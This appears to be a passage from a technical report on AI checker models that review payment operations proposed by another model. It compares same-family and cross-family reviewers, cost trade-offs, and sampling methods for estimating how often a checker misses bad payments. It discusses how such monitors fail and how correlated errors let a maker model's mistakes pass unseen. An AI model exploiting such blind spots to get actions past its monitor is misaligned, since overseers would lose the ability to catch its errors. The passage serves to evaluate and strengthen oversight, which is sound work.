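The larger Qwen model was a better partner for the small Qwen model than Safeguard, which is from another family. Together, the two Qwen models approved fewer forbidden requests and 145 more valid ones than the small Qwen model and Safeguard did. The small Qwen model also approved 11 of the 12 requests that Safeguard wrongly approved, compared with about 7 expected if their errors had been independent.

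These results don't rule out a benefit from a second family, because the models judged requests that neither had proposed. But they show that using a different family is not enough. A company should first set a maximum miss rate and a maximum false alarm rate, then look for a second family among the models that meet both limits.

Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B prevented one wrong approval but blocked 171 valid requests. More than a third of the requests in this test were forbidden. If only 5% of a company's requests were forbidden and the error rates stayed the same, a wrong approval would have to cost about 1,900 times as much as a wrong refusal to justify the second reviewer. If each wrong refusal took £10 of staff time to resolve, the break-even point would be about £19,000, so the second reviewer would be worthwhile for the £48,000 payment but not for most invoices. This estimate is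 fragile because it depends on a single wrong approval.

A second supplier would also receive the company's invoices and bank details. The company could avoid this by running Qwen3.5-27B or Safeguard on its own servers, since both have published weights. It could also send less data, but a checker can't compare account numbers it doesn't receive. The policy engine could compare them instead and send the checker only the result.

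If the company can't use a model from a second family as the checker, it could use a fresh instance of the maker's model and require the supplier's confirmation. This would be safer against a forged notice than a checker from another family that saw only the notice.

### Measuring a deployed checker

A company can badly misjudge its checker if it counts only the bad payments the checker stops, as the other part of AuthorizationPairs shows. That part has 50 scenarios, each with one fixed operation and four versions of the evidence about permission. Two versions make the operation valid and two make it forbidden, so a reviewer that always gives the same answer is right only half the time. Three security experts labelled all 200 cases and initially agreed on 186.

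Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to list its findings and evidence along with each decision. In each of three runs, it allowed only 1 or 2 of the 80 forbidden operations in the test set, but also only 10 to 13 of the 80 valid ones. Most of the blocks came from formatting errors rather than caution, because 117 to 124 of its 160 answers were malformed and the system blocked every operation whose answer it couldn't read. When the researchers forced the model to use the right format, it allowed 68 or 69 of the valid operations and up to 6 of the forbidden ones.

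The company should therefore count unreadable answers separately from denials. It can also build its own matched cases, such as the same £48,000 payment with and without a record of the supplier's confirmation. In the benchmark's scenario about reconfirming a new bank account, five of the eight reviewers judged all four versions correctly, and the other three allowed the operation every time.

Matched cases test whether the checker responds to evidence, but the miss rate on the maker's own errors has to come from real proposals:

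1. The company stores each proposal, the exact prompt the checker received, and the verdict.
2. Staff investigate every denied payment and a random sample of approved ones. They use evidence the checker did not have, such as a call to the supplier.
3. They scale up the number of bad payments in the sample to estimate how many the checker missed in total.
4. They divide that estimate by the total number of bad payments, missed and caught.

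Suppose the checker approves 922 of 1,000 payments and denies 78, and staff find that 40 of the denied payments were bad. They also investigate 300 of the approved payments and find three bad ones. This suggests that about 9.2 of the 922 were bad, so the miss rate is 9.2/(9.2 + 40), or about 19%. Staff investigate 378 payments instead of 1,000, but because the sample contains only three misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 40%. The company would need several months of samples to narrow that range.

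Each invoice should be scored once, by its outcome after all retries. If the checker denies a bad payment twice and then approves it, the company has lost the money, so recording two catches and one miss would overstate the checker's performance.

The company can also use the confirmed errors to test whether a checker from another model family would help. It can give each error to a fresh instance of the maker's model and to a strong model from the other family, with the same documents and instructions, and repeat each check several times. The set must include errors that only the random sample revealed, because using only errors the current checker already caught would overstate its catch rate. The company should collect new errors whenever it changes the maker's model, since the new model will make different ones.

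A single comparison may not settle whether the outside model catches more errors than the maker's model. In a test with 50 errors, if the outside model caught five that the maker's model missed, and missed none that the maker's model caught, the difference could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.06).
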